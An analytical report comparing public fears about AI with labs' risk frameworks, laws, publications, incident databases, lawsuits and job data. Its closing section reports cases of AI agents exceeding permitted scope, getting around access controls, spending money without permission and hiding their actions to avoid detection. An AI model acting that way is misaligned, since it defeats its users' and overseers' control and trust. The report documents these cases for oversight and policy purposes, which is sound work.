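Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used its categories in the GPT-6.2 system card in November 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The table shows which risks each company tracks.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
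|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | no | under research | yes |
| Cyber attacks | no | yes | yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | yes | yes | yes |
| Models that act against their developers | yes | under research | yes |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | no | no (removed in 2025) | yes (added in 2025) |
| Jobs, privacy, bias, energy | no | no | no |

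"Under research" means OpenAI thinks the ability could contribute to severe harm but doesn't yet meet its criteria for a threshold. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI says nobody can fully study the risk without access to classified information.

A company may also act on a risk that has no threshold. Anthropic's framework has none for cyber attacks, but its Fable models block certain cybersecurity tasks.

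Meta's 2025 framework focused on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's framework from the same year covered malicious use and loss of control.

These frameworks come closest to addressing job loss in their thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all of its own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if AI research speeds up enough that one year brings as much progress as two did before. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Both companies have therefore defined what it would mean for AI to do certain people's work, but they are concerned with how fast AI would then improve, not with what would happen to the researchers.

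### How a threshold works

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if it can meaningfully help a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021, so repeating facts that were already easy to look up doesn't count.

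OpenAI first uses automated tests to check whether a model has reached the threshold. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon, through acquiring and producing the agent, to releasing it, and include problems that come up in the laboratory. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

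A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must protect it more strongly against theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. These safeguards could include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users do, or giving access only to people OpenAI trusts. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation.

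Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Its safeguards include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

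OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches its upper threshold, called Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review criticizing the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet decided how it would respond to Critical abilities. The threshold had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached it for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced 11 days later that the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs continued, with stricter isolation from the internet and closer monitoring.

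On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold probably helped to slow OpenAI down, but the company also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough for work to resume.

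Competition can weaken these commitments. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a list of measures it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay if, for instance, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

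OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than that competitor and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion, a risk close to the public's fear of false information. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a separate danger, but the April 2025 version dropped it.

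Under that version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems persuasion poses needed society-wide solutions. Instead, OpenAI would rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also cited its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content comes from.

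Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new framework split safety experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk. But dropping persuasion follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because a manipulated election may injure nobody and the damage would be very hard to price. Critics have a stronger case against the definition itself, which leaves out harm to democracy unless it leads to mass casualties or huge economic losses.

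Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework on 22 September 2025 and set a critical capability level for it (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company uses that term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes situations. The company said it added the level to put its earlier research into practice, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

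Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google representative, asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, said it had developed new tests, some with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described one such method the following March. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group doesn't use AI, another talks to a model with no instructions to manipulate anyone, and the third talks to a model with explicit instructions to do so. The researchers then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour changed too. They assess both how well manipulation works and how often a model tries it.

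Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". OpenAI uses the same word in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws. That framework brought manipulation back as one of four risk categories, 13 months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its other framework. The manipulation category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI has set three tiers of ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation.

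OpenAI and Google disagree mainly about when to look for the risk of influence operations. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, because the risk depends on how people use the model. That is reasonable, but monitoring can find a campaign only after it has started, and a company can monitor only the services it runs. Google's approach at least gives it something to measure before it decides whether to release a model.

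### Legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

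The harm must also come about in one of three ways. A model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

California's bar is much lower than the one OpenAI chose for itself. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths or injuries is at least 40 times California's 50, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times California's $1 billion. Anthropic's own definition gives no number and refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The company deals with California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) did much the same on 28 May, when it published its governance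 framework but kept its older framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's original bill set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law largely into line with California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU takes a broader approach. Its AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. It names four systemic risks:

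- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers who sign the code must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks. Privacy and discrimination could qualify because both involve fundamental rights, but OpenAI's governance framework covers only the four named risks.

### Fears inside and outside the definitions

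All of these definitions cover the use of AI to cause mass casualties and at least the most serious forms of loss of control. The frameworks and laws are therefore meant to prevent harm from both human misuse and autonomous AI agents, the two dangers Quinnipiac asked people to choose between in September.

Job loss falls outside California's definition, however large it gets, because lost wages aren't property damage and separate decisions by thousands of employers aren't a single incident. If AI cost 200,000 people $50,000 each in wages, the $10 billion total would be ten times the law's dollar threshold but still wouldn't count. OpenAI's definition comes closer to covering job loss because it includes economic damage of any kind. But mass unemployment probably wouldn't meet that definition's requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since it could build up over years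 and governments could respond with benefits or retraining.

The requirement for a single incident also excludes much of the harm that people fear AI will do to children and to their own mental health. Dozens of suicides linked to chatbots would not qualify as a catastrophe under California's law if each were a separate incident.

The definitions also leave out most concerns about electricity and privacy. They don't cover higher power bills, a cost shared by millions of households, but a blackout caused by an AI system's cyber attack could count if it did enough damage. They might cover a model that broke into a bank and emptied its accounts, but not a company that collected too much personal information about its customers.

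The EU code covers only some kinds of false information. It covers coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public, but a chatbot making up a medical fact or a teenager making a fake nude image of a classmate doesn't fit any of the four named risks.

The companies defend their frameworks by saying they are only for the worst dangers and that other policies handle the rest. Anthropic says catastrophic risks aren't the only ones it considers important, and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI says it set a high bar for what its framework covers so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Google DeepMind uses its framework alongside Google's general AI principles. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda with headings on youth safety, workers, deepfakes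 and energy, which cover several of the public's main fears.

This is a good reason to keep the frameworks narrow. Companies might take a threshold for biological weapons less seriously if it were listed with 40 other concerns, and a rule about when to delay a model is a poor way to deal with electricity prices. But a usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, and a policy agenda sets out what a company wants governments to do. Neither commits the company to hold back a model because of its likely effect on employment, as a framework can when a model might help someone build a weapon.

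## The public's main fears matched with what labs publish

AI labs publish regularly on employment, fraud and propaganda, but mostly in economics or security reports rather than safety papers. They publish less on emotional reliance, electricity, privacy and the loss of human skills.

### Jobs and inequality

Anthropic's main publication on work is the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. In January, Anthropic (2026) explained how Claude sorts anonymised conversations by answering set questions about them, such as how complex the task was and whether it was for work.

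In a labour-market paper that Anthropic published that March, Massenkoff and McCrory turn this usage data into a score for each occupation, using a database of tasks in about 800 American occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Covered tasks get full credit if users hand them over completely, and half if users do them together with Claude. The score is the average across all the tasks in the job, weighted by the time each task takes. If a clerk spent half the week on fully automated tasks, a quarter on shared ones and the rest on tasks that nobody uses Claude for, the score would be 62.5%.

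Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the workers who scored zero with unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. They found that the gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would pick up a deep recession among office workers but could miss a small rise in unemployment.

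They did find a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25, who were 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of these people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. In July, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, still saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

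Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), reported that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. They fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the company tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would still have doubled. A fast-growing AI company is a poor guide to other employers, although about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

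OpenAI looks more at what could happen to jobs next. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 occupations by how much of the work AI could do, whether the job needs a human, and how much demand would grow if the service became cheaper. For example, AI could do most of a court reporter's work, but in most places a person must certify the transcript.

Growth in demand can turn a loss of jobs into a gain. Suppose AI cuts both the labour needed per unit of a service and its price by 10%. If demand then rises by 8%, which is Richmond's estimate for home health aides, the service needs about 3% fewer workers (1.08 × 0.9 = 0.97). If demand rises by 15%, it needs about 3.5% more.

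Richmond put 18% of American jobs, or about 27 million, at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations that may shrink but will still need people, 12% are in occupations that could grow, and 46% are likely to change less. Richmond doesn't present these figures as forecasts, and they depend heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, which estimated both the need for humans and the growth in demand. People use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as in jobs under less pressure, but heavy use doesn't show that employers are cutting jobs.

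The labs also ask workers what they expect. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) began a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of that group (about 4% of all respondents) gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

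Respondents who handed over more of their work to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that this was because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample was also unrepresentative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

This research is mainly about the number of jobs and who might lose them. Much less of it is about inequality, such as whether income is shifting from workers to the owners of AI.

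### Emotional reliance, children and mental health

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. They kept only labels such as "loneliness" or "dependence", so nobody had to read the conversations. They compared a random group of ChatGPT voice mode users with the mode's heaviest users, those who ranked among the top 1,000 on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend.

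Usage data can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely or lonely people use it more, so the two institutions also ran an experiment, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each of nine groups got a different combination of ChatGPT version (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject).

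At the same level of use, people who spoke with either voice version of ChatGPT ended the month less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Across all versions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

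This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the harm. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the experiment is a weak test of what several hours a day might do.

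Strauss and colleagues counted papers through March 2025 and found none from companies on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Fang and colleagues' paper is dated that same month, so the finding was out of date almost immediately.

Anthropic and OpenAI later published estimates of how common emotional use is. In June 2025, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

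Children are missing from most of this work. The participants in the experiment had an average age of 40, and Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18.

### False information and crime

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have shut down. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months. Anthropic's report for March 2025, which Strauss and colleagues summarise, described recruitment fraud, malware and a network of social media bots used for political influence. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

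Outsiders could hardly get these details, since only the company can see what a suspect asked its model to do. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't count the accounts they missed. An increase in reported cases could mean more crime or better detection. The reports also leave out people who run a downloadable model, such as Meta's Llama, on their own computers. They leave out military use under a contract too, because it doesn't break the company's rules.

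Strauss and colleagues object that these disclosures focus on users with bad intentions. A company pursuing profit can cause similar damage, for example by making a chatbot too hard to stop using, and an investigation of suspicious accounts won't find that.

On deepfakes, the labs publish mostly about labelling. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a hidden signal to AI-made images, audio, video and text, which detection software can look for. In 2024, the company reported a test of the text version on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images, but taking a screenshot removes it. Labels can help people find out where a picture came from, but they don't measure how many people a fake picture deceived.

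### Electricity, privacy, skills and bias

Google published a measurement of its AI's electricity use in August 2025. The median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and the idle machines Google keeps ready for busy periods. A narrower method that counted only the active AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours. At the higher figure, 1,000 prompts use as much electricity as a one-kilowatt heater does in about 14 minutes.

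That figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and a median text prompt is a poor guide to the energy needed to generate videos or run agents for hours. Other labs have disclosed less about everyday use. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain the calculation. Google and Meta also publish their total electricity use every year, but these totals include services such as video and advertising.

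The labs' published work on privacy is mainly about keeping data secure. Strauss and colleagues found a noticeable amount of work on privacy and security at Google, which they attribute to its commercial interest in secure cloud services. The labs have also developed ways to study conversations without employees reading them, such as Anthropic's Clio. These methods protect users during research, but they also show how much a company can learn from private conversations. They don't measure how often the harms people fear occur, such as personal information reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

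Research on human skills has produced conflicting results. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of Claude users said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more were just as likely as others to say they learned more. But Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments, and that skills can erode even while someone feels they are learning.

An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic published in January 2026, gives more reason to worry. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar coding tool, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The experiment was small and covered a single session, but it measured what people knew rather than what they thought they had learned.

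In October 2024, OpenAI published a study of bias that tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. It found that less than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly treat bias as a question of a model's personality to be settled before release, rather than as a pattern of errors that affects some groups of users more than others. OpenAI's study is a partial exception because it used real ChatGPT conversations.

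### How the fears and publications compare

The table gives each harm one of three levels for each kind of publication. The rules are as follows:

- Regular: for safety papers, at least one category in Delaney and colleagues' count is mainly about this harm. For system cards, both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and Google's Gemini 4 Argon report have a section on it. For frameworks, at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a threshold for it. For other publications, at least two labs have each published on it more than once.
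- Occasional: at least one lab has covered the harm, but not enough to qualify as regular.
- None found: a search or a full reading that should have turned up the harm found nothing.

"Not counted" means that nobody has searched that kind of publication for mentions of the harm in a way that would justify one of these levels. The polls column summarises five surveys of a wide range of harms, plus some narrower polls.

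| Fear | Standing in polls | Safety papers | System cards | Frameworks | Other lab publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and inequality | first or second in three of five surveys | not counted | occasional | none found | regular |
| False information and deepfakes | top three in all five | occasional | regular | occasional | regular |
| Privacy and surveillance | high when listed, lower when people answer freely | occasional | occasional | none found | occasional |
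| Children, mental health and emotional reliance | high when listed, rarely volunteered | none found | occasional | none found | occasional |
| Human skills and relationships | top three in three of five | not counted | not counted | none found | occasional |
| Electricity and data centres | high in polls on data centres, low for AI in general | not counted | occasional | none found | occasional |
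| Bias | high when listed, rarely volunteered | occasional | occasional | none found | occasional |
| Criminal and military misuse | scams second in one survey, crime fourth in another | regular | regular | regular | regular |
| Loss of control and extinction | third in Pew's written answers, lower among Claude users | regular | regular | regular | regular |

Some of these levels overstate how much labs publish about the public's fears. Jobs are rated occasional in system cards only because a few developers mention the working conditions of people who label data. The level for misuse reflects research on crime and weapons much more than research on military targeting. False information is rated regular in system cards because OpenAI tests for factual errors and Google tests for manipulation, which are different problems. Loss of control is rated regular in the last column because OpenAI has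 published several announcements about the risks of its Astra model and Anthropic has published reports on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work.

The last column shows that labs publish at least occasionally on all nine harms, but they publish almost nothing on some narrower ones, such as the effect of data centres on household bills.

The wider definition adds the most coverage on employment. Economists at Anthropic and OpenAI publish on it repeatedly, but someone who read only safety papers could conclude that the labs ignored it. The gap in research on false information also shrinks, because reports on closed accounts and work on labelling add to a small number of papers.

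The gap is large for the loss of human skills. People raise this fear without prompting, but the best evidence from a lab is an experiment with 52 programmers. Research on emotional reliance is better. It draws on millions of conversations and a four-week experiment, but it covers few children. Privacy is harder to judge because labs do a good deal of technical work on it, but that work doesn't address people's distrust of the companies themselves.

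Under the wider definition, six of the nine fears still have no threshold in the frameworks. The labs have started to measure most everyday harms but have not committed to act on the results.

Misuse and loss of control are the only harms covered regularly in every column. The public fears both, so the labs' safety research is not concentrated on dangers that only researchers care about. Labs closely study some topics that pollsters rarely ask about, such as AI that speeds up AI research or how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. Most of these are technical parts of the problem of keeping AI under control.

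The table also doesn't show the large differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI produced nearly all the studies of work and emotional reliance described above, Google published the most detailed figures on electricity, and xAI produced none of this work. A fear can therefore count as regularly studied even though some of the companies building the most capable models have published little or nothing on it.

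## Incident records, lawsuits and job figures

Recorded harms from AI resemble the public's fears more than the topics AI labs publish on. Scams, fake political videos and false legal citations make up much of the AI Incident Database, and several US states are suing OpenAI over harm to teenagers and other users. Job loss is the main exception, since it ranks high in many polls but accounts for few recorded cases.

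### How the databases collect cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, invites anyone to submit reports of harm or near harm from AI in use. Its staff also search the news for cases, including old ones. By mid-November 2026, the case numbers had passed 1,800.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automates the work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model then discards AI events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest. An event is an incident if AI led to harm and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to it. Harm means injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights (including labour and intellectual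 property rights), or damage to property, communities or the environment.

The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard even if the first check classified it as an incident. The OECD doesn't verify the articles.

The OECD's monitor records far more cases than the AI Incident Database, partly because it is automated. Its total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,027 by mid-November, or roughly 34 a day, while the AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day from May to July. The monitor also has a wider scope, so its list includes a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulation. It can count an event twice, because it is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days later as a separate event.

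### Recorded cases by type of harm

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) grouped the 148 cases that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, and had earlier grouped the 109 cases added from February to April. The table merges a few groups so that the two periods match, and matches each group to the closest of the nine harm categories used for the polls.

| Type of case | February–April | May–July | Closest harm category |
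|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 | crime |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 | false information |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 | false information |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 | none |
| Fake sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 | 12 | deepfakes |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | privacy, deepfakes |
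| Chatbots and self-harm, delusions or violence | 9 | 11 | children and mental health |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | crime, loss of control |
| Policing and other public-sector decisions | 7 | 8 | surveillance, bias, military use |
| Employment, pricing, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 | jobs and inequality |

Political fakes, document errors and fake sexual images together make up 38% of the cases from May to July. All three fall under false information and deepfakes, the public's most consistent fear. Many of the scams use deepfakes too.

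But Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often each harm happens. Of the 25 political cases, 14 come from Kosovo, where Atherton searched local news for incidents that the foreign press had missed. Without the Kosovo cases, there would be as many political cases as chatbot cases, but the combined share for false information and deepfakes would still be 31%.

Few of the cases are about job loss. The three cases in the last row for February to April all concern gambling. The five for May to July include one alleging that Californian petrol stations coordinated prices and one about hiring software that allegedly scored applicants in secret. Neither roundup has a group for biological weapons, which are among the labs' concerns.

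Each case also counts once, however many people it affects. One entry covers a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam. Another covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. A third covers Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before a 2023 earthquake in Turkey. A ranking by number of people harmed could look very different.

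The order also changes with the sorting method. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to classify the whole database by cause, and it puts the most cases under malicious actors, the vast majority of them fraud and targeted manipulation. Its classifications agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, from the documentation software company Paligo, sorts more than 1,400 cases from the same database by the kind of damage done. Physical safety is the largest category at 20%, followed by financial loss (16%), psychological harm (14%) and violations of civil liberties (13%). According to PPC Land (2026), Paligo used keywords where the database had no labels, so small differences between its categories may not mean much.

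Growth in reported cases is also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025's total had passed 2024's by the end of October. Over those years, more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it. The OECD found that incidents and hazards had fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore compares the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives. This removes the effect of overall growth in reporting, but it still measures what journalists choose to cover.

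### Lawsuits over chatbots

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and British Columbia sued in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

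OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT but acknowledged that no system is perfect. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls and stronger safeguards. The company said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although polls now find more worry about AI among Democrats. Few people mention harm to children unprompted in surveys, yet it has produced one of the strongest official responses to any harm from AI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about AI agents that hack, a danger that labs study closely.

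The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm chatbots do. It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. The states' cases may depend instead on what OpenAI told the public about safety, because the states are following a consumer-protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. Lawsuits and incident databases also overlap. One case in the February to April roundup comes from a suit alleging that ChatGPT romanticised suicide in conversations with a Colorado man who later died, so counting both the suit and the database entry would count his death twice.

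Copyright holders have also sued AI companies. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle a class action by authors for $1.5 billion.

### Layoffs and unemployment

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is an average of about 5,000 a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports about 1,200 such layoffs in October 2026.

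These numbers are small relative to the American economy. The estimates in OpenAI's jobs study imply about 150 million US jobs, so the layoffs over three and a half years are roughly 0.14% of that total. HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026. Even if everyone in Goldman's count were still out of work, they would account for little more than 0.1 percentage points of that rate.

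The damage is more visible in particular occupations. Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above the industry average. This may not show up in the national unemployment rate, especially if other work is growing. Goldman also estimates that construction related to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict. Few graphic designers could move into those jobs, which may disappear when the buildings are finished.

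Goldman's count could be too high or too low. It covers only job cuts that companies publicly announced and explicitly linked to AI, according to *高盛AI报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Wilkins doubts that AI is always the real cause, because evidence that it makes workers more productive is still scarce. The count also leaves out reduced hiring, such as the possible fall that Anthropic's economists found among people aged 22 to 25. CFi.CN also reports that companies now more often blame market and economic conditions for cuts. AI may be replacing fewer people, or companies may have become less willing to mention it.

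Larger losses may still come. In October, Goldman estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Out of 150 million jobs, that would be nearly 14 million, or about 65 times the layoffs counted so far. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make such layoffs. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the public's fears, which in most polls are about the coming years.

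When a large employer announces job cuts, the incident databases can record them. The OECD lists a plan by Barclays to cut around 5,000 jobs by the end of 2026, mainly because of AI. The plan counts as one entry, just as a fake photograph of a politician would.

### Models that exceed their limits

Labs and evaluators keep their own records of models that break rules. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. By mid-October its disclosure page had 19 reports, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some of these cases, models got around access controls or spent money without permission. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

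*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and took steps to hide something or avoid detection. These cases support the labs' interest in control and monitoring because they show that such behaviour occurs in practice. Its frequency can't be calculated from them, because neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many times agents followed their instructions.

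Outsiders can easily miss cases inside a company. MIT classed only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as pre-deployment. People who see a deepfake advertisement can report it, but only the developer's staff may see a model misbehave in training. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a case that outside reporting made public. OpenAI said then that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A company that discloses 19 cases could have safer models than one that discloses none.

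### Harms that leave no record

Slow changes rarely produce an incident. Neither of Atherton's roundups has a group for the loss of human skills, which ranked in the top three in three of the five broad surveys. If a student learns less by leaving essays to a chatbot, there is no single event for a journalist to report. Most emotional reliance also goes unrecorded. The two roundups together include 20 chatbot cases, while OpenAI estimated that well over a million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

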